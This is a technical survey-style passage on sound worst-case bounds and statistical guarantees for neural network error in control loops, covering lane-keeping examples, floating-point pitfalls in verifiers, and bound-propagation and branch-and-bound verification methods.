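# Sound worst-case bounds and statistical guarantees for the error of learned components in cyber-physical systems

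## Learned components in control loops and the error they introduce

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as a car with lane assistance or an aircraft on autopilot. In many such systems, part of the software is now a learned component, usually a neural network, which engineers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The network's output is rarely exactly right. If a camera network places a car 10 cm to the left of its true position, the steering responds to the wrong position, and the resulting movement affects the next camera image. To show that the car stays in its lane, engineers need a justified limit on the network's error.

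Researchers bound the error of a learned component in two main ways. A sound bound comes from symbolic computation, which works with whole sets of values instead of individual test cases. It holds for every case that a stated model allows. A statistical guarantee comes from a sample of measured errors and holds with a stated probability. For both, researchers must first specify which error they are bounding.

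### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. At each time step a sensor measures the plant, a perception network turns the measurement into a few useful numbers, a controller computes a command from those numbers, and the plant moves in response. Then the cycle repeats from wherever the plant has ended up. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write one step of this closed loop as

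x' = f(x, u),  z = p(x),  y = nn(z),  u = h(y).

Here x is the state (position, velocity and whatever else determines how the plant will move) and x' is the state one step later. The function f describes the plant's dynamics, p is the camera or other sensor, z is the image, nn is the perception network, y is its output, h is the controller and u is the command.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies, in simulation, a lane-keeping system with these parts. A camera on a small electric vehicle produces a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels. A network called LaneNet, the only learned component, marks the pixels that belong to lane markings. Conventional geometry reduces those pixels to two numbers, the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. A standard steering formula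 converts these into a steering angle.

A network can also replace the controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of a yearly exercise in which research groups run their verification tools on such loops. In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration. The network receives the true values of these inputs, not estimates from a camera.

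The last place a learned component can appear is f itself. Where nobody has trustworthy equations for the plant, engineers can train a network to predict the next state from the current state and command. This network may run only on the analyst's computer and never in the vehicle, but its error still matters because a proof about the wrong dynamics does not apply to the real vehicle.

These divisions depend on the software having separate parts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), an enthusiastic overview, describes an industry moving from modular pipelines to single networks that map raw sensor data to steering and acceleration. Its main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. An end-to-end network need not produce a position estimate at any stage.

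### What each error is measured against

Component error is the difference between what a learned component outputs and a stated reference value. The reference varies from case to case, and sometimes there isn't a good one.

For a perception network, the reference is the true value of the quantity it estimates, such as the car's actual distance from the lane centre. A simulator supplies this value exactly. On a real vehicle, Hsieh and colleagues suggest taking it from a more accurate sensor such as GPS, whose own error then becomes part of the measured error. For an emergency-braking benchmark, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the average error in estimated distance to an obstacle, which does not limit the error on any one image. Over images held back from training, the average was 0.384 m for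 a small convolutional network and 0.166 m for a much larger attention-based network.

When the learned component is a controller, its error is usually measured against the commands of a slower controller that it imitates. Often this is a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to choose its next commands. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) defines the error as the network's command minus the optimal one, and argues that a largest error must exist because both commands stay bounded on a bounded set of states. The argument is correct but doesn't show how large that error is. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the error as a disturbance added to the command, designs the predictive controller to tolerate disturbances up to a chosen size, and then requires a network whose error provably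 stays within that size. A design step like this seems necessary because, as *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out, small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee that a system is stable or respects its constraints.

A controller trained by trial and error, such as the one in the emergency-braking benchmark, has no reference controller to compare it with. One can check whether the car stops in time, but there is no "correct" braking command for each state, so there is no component error to bound. End-to-end driving networks have a similar problem. Engineers could compare a network's steering with a human driver's, but Nebot and Berrio Perez note that human responses to unusual situations may be inconsistent, so the reference is least consistent in the cases that worry people most.

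The error of a learned dynamics model is the difference between the state it predicts and the state the real plant reaches from the same starting state under the same command. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the mismatch between an identified model and the true system remains difficult to quantify, and that identification methods for nonlinear systems still have notable limitations. This is partly because engineers know the plant's response only for the states and commands that somebody has tried.

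### Replacing the camera with an error term

Perception is where direct verification looks most hopeless, because the input is an image. The standard way around this begins with a definition. Let g(x) be the quantity that the network should estimate, and let v be the network's output minus g(x). Then

y = g(x) + v.

This is an identity, so it holds for any network. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) use a linear version of it in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, with a dashboard camera as their example. They treat the camera and the network together as one noisy "virtual sensor" that measures position directly. They see no reason for perception errors to be Gaussian, so they assume instead that the error is bounded.

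Given a limit on the error v, a verifier (a program that checks whether a property holds) can work with the plant equations, the steering formula and that limit, without the pixels. This leaves it much less to handle, because an image in the lane-keeping system consists of 393,216 numbers and v consists of two.

Without this step, it is hard to say what the verifier should check. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) observes that not every array of pixel values is a valid real-world image. A bound that covered all arrays would have to include television static and would probably be too large to use. A bound that covered only images of roads would need a mathematical definition of those images.

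In the more general version of their method, Hsieh and colleagues replace the perception system with a set of possible outputs for each state. If that set always contains the real output, anything a verifier proves about the simplified loop also holds for the original. They acknowledge that proving this containment is as hard as the original problem, so they instead measure how often the network's outputs fall inside the set.

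Keeping only the limit on v also discards information about how the error depends on the state and on conditions such as lighting. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by giving the sensor an environment variable drawn from an unknown distribution. For example, a car at the same offset gets different images at noon and at dusk, and the errors differ. A verifier that uses only the limit has to allow any error within it at every step, including sequences of errors that would not occur on any road. The resulting analysis is conservative, meaning it errs on the safe side.

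An alternative is to model the images. Akinwande and colleagues train a small generative network to render the camera image for a given state and a given range of physical conditions, then verify the loop with this network in place of the camera. On a grayscale version of the braking benchmark, using an image generator from earlier work, their procedure classified all 10,000 cells of starting states, 6,536 as safe and 3,464 as containing a failure. This took 1,043 GPU-hours. The guarantees hold for the generator, but as they acknowledge, no formal result connects it to the camera, so this approach also leaves a gap between the model and the real sensor.

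### Two claims about the same error

Write |v| for the size of the error and η for the proposed limit. The two kinds of claim are then:

- Sound bound: for every allowed x, |v| ≤ η.
- Statistical guarantee: with probability at least 1 − α, |v| ≤ η.

The definition of "allowed" must cover the environment as well as the state, for instance every offset within the lane in dry daylight. The sound bound is false if even one allowed case has a larger error. The statistical guarantee permits larger errors, but the probability that a new case's error exceeds η must be at most α. Conformal prediction is a common way to compute η from errors on held-out data.

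The statistical claim must define a case, such as a single image or a whole drive. With α = 0.01 for each image, a drive of 1,000 images could contain ten violations on average. Geng and colleagues therefore guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within its limit at every step of a trajectory.

Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees both have drawbacks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes worst-case guarantees as hard to obtain for large systems and dependent on assumptions about the environment. According to the report, probabilistic guarantees are more feasible but may miss rare events and rely on assumptions about the distribution of inputs.

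### Reachable sets and safety specifications

A limit on v applies only to a component, so verifiers compute reachable sets to determine how the whole car can behave. The reachable set at a given time contains every state that the system can be in at that time, from any permitted starting state and with any permitted sequence of errors. The system meets a safety specification if no reachable set contains a state that the specification forbids.

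In the lane-keeping study, a state is unsafe if the car is more than half a lane width from the centre. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap between the cars must be at least 10 m plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. Some specifications also include a goal that the system must reach.

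Tools usually can't compute the exact reachable set of a nonlinear system, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the exact one and possibly other states. If the over-approximation avoids the unsafe states, so does the exact set. If it doesn't, the result may be a false alarm, because the system may never reach those states. Simulation, by contrast, can expose a real failure but can also miss one, because even many successful runs leave other starting states and error sequences untested.

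### A lane-keeping example

A very small system is enough to show how the error bound and the safety claim connect. Let x be a car's lateral offset from the lane centre, in metres. A camera network estimates the offset, and at each step the controller steers to remove half of the estimate:

x' = x + u,  u = −0.5y,  y = x + v.

The car starts at most 0.2 m from the centre of the lane. The lane margin is 0.9 m, the distance a car 1.8 m wide can move sideways from the centre of a 3.6 m lane before its side crosses a marking.

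This leaves out heading, speed and steering limits, all of which the lane-keeping study includes, but an aircraft-taxiing benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use has a similarly simple control rule. A network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading error from an 8-by-16-pixel image, and the steering angle is −0.74 times the offset estimate minus 0.44 times the heading-error estimate.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

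x' = x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v.

If |v| ≤ η, it follows that

|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5η.

The right-hand side is the average of |x| and η, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the offset starts at no more than 0.2 m, it therefore never exceeds the larger of 0.2 m and η. With η = 0.3 m, the reachable sets extend 0.2 m, 0.25 m, 0.275 m and so on to either side of the centre, approaching 0.3 m without passing it. With η = 0.1 m, they shrink.

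The car is therefore safe if η is below 0.9 m. This condition is close to the best possible, given only a limit on v. Suppose that η is 1 m and that the network places the car 1 m too far to the left at every step. A car that starts 0.2 m to the right of centre then moves to 0.6 m, 0.8 m, 0.9 m and 0.95 m, and is over the line on the fourth step. A steady error in one direction is plausible. Hsieh and colleagues found that the average output of their perception system differed from the true value in some parts of the state space.

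The bound on v needs to hold only while the car is in the lane. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) uses an error bound of this kind, valid only while the state remains in a stated region. The car starts in the lane. As long as the bound holds, the next offset is again at most the larger of 0.2 m and η. This keeps the car in the lane, so the bound holds at the next step as well.

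The algebra holds however η was obtained. If η is a sound bound below 0.9 m, the car in this model stays in its lane from every permitted start. If η is below 0.9 m but the errors are only known to stay within it for a whole drive with probability at least 1 − α, the car stays in its lane for that drive with at least that probability. A test report whose largest recorded error is well under 0.9 m establishes neither guarantee by itself, because it covers only the tested images. Justifying an η below 0.9 m for the images the camera will capture on the road requires either computing over every case in a model of the camera and the network or arguing from a sample to new drives.

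## What a sound bound claims, and about which object

A verifier that covers every case in a model takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property such as |v| ≤ 0.3 m, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it returns "true" for holds, and complete if it returns "true" for every property that holds.

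Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues mention a less trivial example, a program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" if it finds none. It is complete because it cannot find a counterexample when none exists, but unsound because it can miss a real one.

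If a sound but incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, the property may or may not hold. Samari and colleagues draw the same distinction for abstractions that replace a continuous system with finitely many cells. If the abstraction is sound, a controller that works on the cells can be carried over to the continuous system, but failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

### A sound bound can be useless

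The lane-keeping car of the previous section is safe if η is below 0.9 m. Suppose that the software clips the network's output to ±2 m and that the true offset x lies within ±0.9 m. Then

|v| = |y − x| ≤ |y| + |x| ≤ 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 m.

This bound is sound even for a network with random weights, but at more than three times the limit, it is too large to be useful. Tighter clipping doesn't fix this, because clipping at ±c gives a bound of c + 0.9 m, which never falls below 0.9 m. A useful bound therefore has to depend on what the network computes.

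Suppose the largest error over all allowed images is 0.25 m. This bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound is sound. A bound of 0.4 m is sound but looser. A figure of 0.2 m, perhaps the largest error in a test campaign, is not a sound bound.

The result of an analysis is sound if every step is conservative, for example by rounding upper limits up. A single step that understates the error can make the result unsound, however conservative the other steps are.

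Even when a bound of 0.25 m is sound and tight, the real error on the road can reach 1.2 m, because cases can occur there that the model leaves out.

### Cases outside the model

Gaussian noise has unbounded support, so it exceeds any finite bound with positive probability. If the model adds such noise to the position estimate, no finite η is sound except the trivial one that clipping provides. Engineers often truncate the noise, say at four standard deviations. A bound can be sound for the truncated noise, but untruncated Gaussian noise exceeds four standard deviations about once in 16,000 samples, or roughly every nine minutes at 30 images per second.

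If the model describes a clean lens, the bound doesn't apply to a muddy one. Engineers could add mud to the model, but if mud covers the whole lens, the image no longer depends on where the car is. The network then outputs the same number c at every offset, and its error at one edge of the lane is |c| + 0.9 m. Any sound bound that includes this case is therefore at least 0.9 m, which is too large for the safety argument. The engineers have to exclude this case and detect a blocked lens some other way.

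The car can also leave the range of states that the verifier covered. In the earlier lane model this can't happen, but that model has no wind. Let a gust move the car by at most W in each step:

|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5η + W.

With η = 0.3 m and |x| ≤ 0.9 m, the right-hand side is at most 0.6 m + W. The argument therefore holds for gusts that push the car less than 0.3 m per step. A stronger gust can push the car to an offset where nobody has bounded the network's error.

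In all of these cases the theorem remains true. Its premises fail, so it no longer applies to the car.

### The exact network, the running program and the car

The statement "the network's error is at most 0.3 m" can refer to three different objects:

- a mathematical function with real-number weights and exact sums
- the program on the car's computer, which rounds its results as it goes
- the physical car, with its lens, its tyres and the wind

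*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the exact-arithmetic, 32-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer versions of a network as separate interpretations, and a proof about one does not automatically carry over to another.

Most verifiers work on the exact function, as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes. Let y be the exact output and ŷ the output that the program computes. Then

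|ŷ − x| ≤ |y − x| + |ŷ − y| ≤ η + ρ,

where η bounds the error of the exact network and ρ bounds the effect of rounding. If ρ is a thousandth of a millimetre, it makes no difference to the car. But somebody has to prove that it is that small.

Rounding can break even simple properties of a function. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed value is 0.9375 for an input of 15, but 0.93749994 for an input about 0.000003 larger.

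Better arithmetic can make the program match the exact function, but it cannot correct a mismatch between the program and the car. Samari and colleagues write that accurate models of complex systems are often unavailable, and that existing ones are typically either simplified or too complicated to use. Whether the lens and the wind stay within what the model allows has to be checked empirically.

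### How rounding gets past a proof

Double precision, the common 64-bit format, stores 53 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. Szász and colleagues use this to show that the order of addition can change the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

A neural network mostly computes long sums. Parallel hardware may add the terms in an order that depends on the library, the processor and the batch size, and the order can change the rounded result. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

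In general, interval arithmetic has only theoretical soundness, meaning that its bounds contain the exact result but can miss the one the deployed program computes. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, both additions are exact, so the computed interval is the single value 2^53 + 2. A deployed program that starts from 2^53 and adds the ones separately gets 2^53 under the default rounding, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that two more refined methods, which propagate formulas or symbolic shapes through the network, have the same weakness.

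To test this, they altered a handwritten-digit classifier to contain hidden behaviour triggered by the machine's arithmetic and not by the image. Of the five altered networks, two responded to the number format and three to the order of addition. In one case, a network run in PyTorch on a graphics processor had 98.11% accuracy with batches of ten images and 0.11% with one image per batch.

They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight missed the hidden behaviour when it depended on a number format other than the verifier's own, but detected it in the easiest of the order-dependent networks. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also detected it in the intermediate one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck because the methods don't guarantee it.

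No verifier detected the hardest order-dependent network, but its hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight software and hardware settings the researchers tried. They argue that a sound verifier should detect it anyway, because nobody can easily list the orders that a complex machine might use. Their argument follows from the definition of practical soundness, but this result is weaker evidence of danger in deployment than the others.

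### Networks that nobody tampered with

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, obtained an earlier result without altering weights. They trained image classifiers to be robust, meaning that small changes to an image should not change its label. They dimmed test images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just certified them, and then searched for a permitted change that altered the label in the running program. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

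CROWN, an incomplete verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify the borderline cases. This protection was accidental, and Jia and Rinard got around it by constructing their own network. They also warn against fixing the problem with an arbitrary margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999.

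Murray asked whether a loose bound protects a formally verified certifier that computes without rounding from issuing false certificates. The certifier deliberately overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Murray still found false certificates for ordinarily trained networks, but only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

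Murray altered the weights of the digit classifier to amplify rounding, and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard size, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images.

These results suggest that rounding probably adds very little to the error of a lane network that a company trains itself, although all of the experiments used classifiers. If the company instead buys the network from a supplier it doesn't trust, a proof about the exact function is not enough, because the supplier could exploit the difference between that function and the rounded computation that runs in the car.

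### Modelling the machine

Szász and colleagues suggest that, on deterministic machines, interval methods become practically sound if they follow the program's exact order of operations, number format and rounding rules. Engineers must then know all of these details and keep them fixed, since a new library or batch size can change the order. If the order is unknown, a verifier would have to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is computationally intractable in general.

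Murray avoids that search with a classical error bound that holds for any order. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error is at most roughly

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values),

where u is 2^−53 in double precision. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 this gives about 2 × 2^−53 × 2^54 = 4. The exact answer is 1, so the range runs from about −3 to 5 and contains both 0 and 1.

His method propagates such a limit through the network. If D bounds the rounding error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α bounds how much the layer can magnify an incoming error and β bounds the layer's own rounding error. The old certificate required the winning label's score to exceed every other label's score by more than L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that difference and ε is the permitted change to the image. The new one requires a difference of more than L·ε + E, where E covers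 rounding both at the test image and at every image within ε of it.

The stricter requirement certifies fewer images, as Murray's figures for 32-bit execution show:

| Dataset | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit execution | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The measurements come from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, and they tighten the rounding bound while keeping it sound. A network of the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on a handwriting task, so the size of the network does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes that loss to the inputs, which are much larger relative to the permitted change.

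Certification takes a few milliseconds per image. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, also accounts for rounding, but in Murray's comparison its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of five models. Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and its theory doesn't cover fused operations or the special behaviour of some accelerators.

Verifying the program code itself would be the most direct way to check the deployed object. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned correct verdicts in 11% of cases and incorrect ones in 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

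### Fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed-point program stores each value as a whole number of equal steps, for example of 1/256 m. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total overflows, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The program still rounds when it converts weights or rescales products, but each rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification.

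Jia and Rinard describe a way to remove the rounding error. If all weights are multiples of one step size and all layer inputs are multiples of another, every exact sum of products is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. As long as the computed sum is off by less than half of that combined step, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

But engineers now have a coarser network. They must either verify it from scratch or bound how far it departs from the original, which gives another ρ to add to η. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives such a bound neuron by neuron. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the error from rounding and clamping together on ACAS Xu, a set of benchmark networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For the two smallest input ranges tested, its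 more precise method produced bounds 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, in 65–80% less time.

### Independently checked proofs

All of this assumes that the verifier's own code is correct. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers it nearly infeasible to prove a mature one correct. It instead favours having the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

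Checking can be far easier than searching. Suppose that a verifier has established a + b ≤ 0.4 and a − b ≤ 0.2, and concludes that a ≤ 0.3. Its certificate is the pair of weights (0.5, 0.5). Half of the first inequality plus half of the second gives a ≤ 0.3, which anyone can confirm by hand. In general, for constraints Ay ≤ b and a conclusion gᵀy ≤ β, the certificate is a list of weights λ. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker confirms that

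λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = gᵀ,  λᵀb ≤ β.

A full proof divides the problem into many smaller cases and supplies a certificate for each.

The proofs therefore tend to be extremely large, which uses up memory and slows the checkers down. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses this by removing steps that the conclusion doesn't need. Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. One of them, PICID, writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues report in *PICID* (2025) that it produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

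The checker also needs scrutiny, because the one built into the verifier Marabou itself uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement with arbitrary-precision arithmetic and a formally verified core, but leaves open whether the entire implementation can be verified. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, offers several checking modes because more reliable modes can usually handle only smaller problems.

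A checked proof concerns only the object that its constraints describe. If the constraints describe exact arithmetic, the proof covers the network computed without rounding, and the program on the car needs a separate bound on rounding error. In Murray's work, a proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates remains unverified. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, tools that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce checkable certificates, and providing them would require formal libraries for probability theory.

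## Computing a sound bound on a neural network

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, so a verifier can bound its output by bounding one operation after another. In the most common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums are linear and easy to handle, so the difficulty comes from ReLU's kink at zero. A neuron is active if z is never negative on the allowed inputs, inactive if z is never positive, and unstable if z can have either sign.

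A network with two neurons and one input is enough to compare the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1),  for x in [−1, 2].

Suppose engineers use it to approximate g(x) = x + 1. The second neuron outputs zero up to x = 1, and f equals g there. Beyond that, f stays at 2 while g rises to 3, so the true error f − g lies in [−1, 0].

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method applies the interval arithmetic of the previous section at every step:

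- x + 1 lies in [0, 3], and so does ReLU(x + 1).
- x − 1 lies in [−2, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
- f lies in [0 − 1, 3 − 0] = [−1, 3].
- g lies in [0, 3], so f − g lies in [−1 − 3, 3 − 0] = [−4, 3].

This takes about as much work as running the network twice. The result is sound but seven times as wide as the true range. Reaching −4 would require the first neuron to output 0, which happens at x = −1, while g equals 3, which happens at x = 2. The method keeps only the limits of each quantity, so it does not account for both depending on the same x.

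Splitting the domain tightens the bound because x varies less within each piece. On [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the error by [−1, 1]. On [1, 2] it gives [−2, 1], so the bound for the whole domain is [−2, 1]. Equal pieces of width w give [−1 − w, w], so getting within 0.01 of the true limits takes 300 pieces. A network with five inputs would need 300 pieces along each input, or about 2.4 trillion in total, so fine splitting is practical only for networks with very few inputs.

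### Keeping the symbols

The alternative is to postpone the numbers. On [−1, 2] the first neuron is active, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1, and

f − g = (x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − (x + 1) = −ReLU(x − 1).

The shared term cancels, and since ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], the error lies in [−1, 0]. This bound is exact and needs no splitting. Such cancellation is very important when bounding component error, because a good network's output and its reference value are nearly the same function of the state. Interval propagation bounds them separately and then subtracts, so even a perfect network would appear to have a large error.

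In this example, the second neuron could stay unchanged. But in a network with thousands of unstable neurons, a verifier has to replace each ReLU with linear bounds before it can cancel terms across layers.

### Linear relaxation

Let z lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On a graph of ReLU against z, the tightest region with straight sides that contains the whole curve is a triangle:

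ReLU(z) ≥ 0,  ReLU(z) ≥ z,  ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the second neuron, z = x − 1 lies in [−2, 1], so the upper side is (x + 1)/3. At x = 1 this allows an output of up to 0.67 although the neuron outputs 0.

CROWN uses one line above the ReLU curve and one below it. Starting from the expression to be bounded, it works backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid. The result is a linear expression in the network's inputs, whose extreme values are easy to compute. In the example, the upper line gives the lower bound f − g ≥ −(x + 1)/3, which is at least −1. The upper bound needs a line below ReLU, and CROWN can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. This gives f − g ≤ −α(x − 1), whose largest value on the domain is 2α. This bound is also exact when α = 0, but it rises to 2 when α = 1.

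The best slope depends on which bound is needed. For an upper bound on f itself over the same domain, the same calculation gives 3 − α, so α = 1 is best. A later method, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

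Other tools propagate shapes forwards through the layers. A zonotope describes every quantity as a linear expression in shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so common terms still cancel. However, its two lines around each ReLU have to be parallel, which loosens the upper limit in the example from 0 to 0.67. Star sets are tighter because they store linear constraints such as the sides of the triangle, but extracting a bound requires solving a linear optimisation problem.

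Relaxation is exact in the first example only because a single neuron is unstable. On the wider domain [−2, 2] both neurons are unstable. The true range of f there is [0, 2], and the methods give:

| Method | Error f − g on [−1, 2] | Output f on [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−4, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 0.67] | [−0.75, 2.75] |
| Linear relaxation, lower slopes 0 or 1 | [−1, 0] | [−1, 3] |
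| Linear relaxation, best lower slopes | [−1, 0] | [−0.25, 2.25] |
| True range | [−1, 0] | [0, 2] |

With badly chosen slopes, relaxation does no better than intervals in the last column. Even the best slopes leave a gap of 0.25 on each side, because the triangles treat each neuron separately and so allow a pair of outputs that no single x produces. In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer widen the limits l and u of the next, which makes the next layer's triangles larger.

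### Exact encodings

To remove the gap, a verifier can describe each ReLU exactly. Mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear expression when some variables must be whole numbers, does this with a switch a that is either 0 or 1. Writing y for the neuron's output,

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 0 these constraints force y = 0, and with a = 1 they force y = z. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. An exact encoding therefore adds one yes-or-no decision for each unstable neuron to the relaxation.

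Satisfiability solvers use logic to make the same decisions about which neurons are active. They try a combination of active and inactive neurons and check whether any input is consistent with it. In the example, the first neuron is inactive only for x ≤ −1 and the second is active only for x ≥ 1, so no input satisfies both conditions. The solver records this conflict and skips every later combination in which the first neuron is inactive and the second is active.

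Both methods are complete in exact arithmetic, but k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations. In practice, learned conflicts and good bounds eliminate most of them, but this is not guaranteed. The general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every ReLU network would also yield fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark based on this connection, called SAT ReLU, which encodes random logical formulas as networks with one hidden layer. One such encoding turns the condition "A or B or not C" into ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, as long as a, b and c are each 0 or 1. To reject values in between, a second output can use a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is 0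 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network can then produce a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution. Three tools solved all 100 instances in 2025. PyRAT, which came third overall that year, found solutions for all 50 formulas that have one, but proved that no solution exists for only 9 of the other 50.

Exact encodings also depend on large general-purpose solvers. Szász and colleagues note that these solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness, in addition to the rounding problems described in the previous section. Some verifiers first run a fast sound method to find neurons that are always active or always inactive, which reduces the number of switches.

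### Branch-and-bound

In branch-and-bound, the verifier first uses a relaxation to compute a bound quickly. If this bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem into the two cases of a yes-or-no decision, bounds each case, and continues with any case that remains unproved.

Suppose the property is that f lies in [0, 2] on the domain [−2, 2], where the best relaxation gave [−0.25, 2.25]. Splitting on the first neuron produces two cases:

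- If it is inactive, x lies in [−2, −1]. The second neuron is inactive as well, and f = 0.
- If it is active, x lies in [−1, 2]. Only the second neuron is unstable, and after recomputing its limits the relaxation gives exactly [0, 2].

One split is enough to prove the property here. For a ReLU network, the procedure is complete in exact arithmetic, because after enough splits no unstable neurons remain and each subproblem is linear. But the number of subproblems can double with each additional neuron that is split.

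A verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including the split constraints in the bound propagation, so that a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once without a separate optimisation solver. According to Szász and colleagues, using graphics processors makes verification significantly more efficient.

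These tools usually decide whether one proposed limit holds, but repeated queries can find a numerical bound. In the lane-keeping example, clipping alone gave a sound limit of 2.9 m. Starting from that limit, testing the midpoint of the remaining interval each time narrows the gap between the last proved limit and the last unproved one to less than 1 cm after nine queries. A query that times out counts as unproved, which can loosen the final bound but keeps it sound.

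### What current tools can solve

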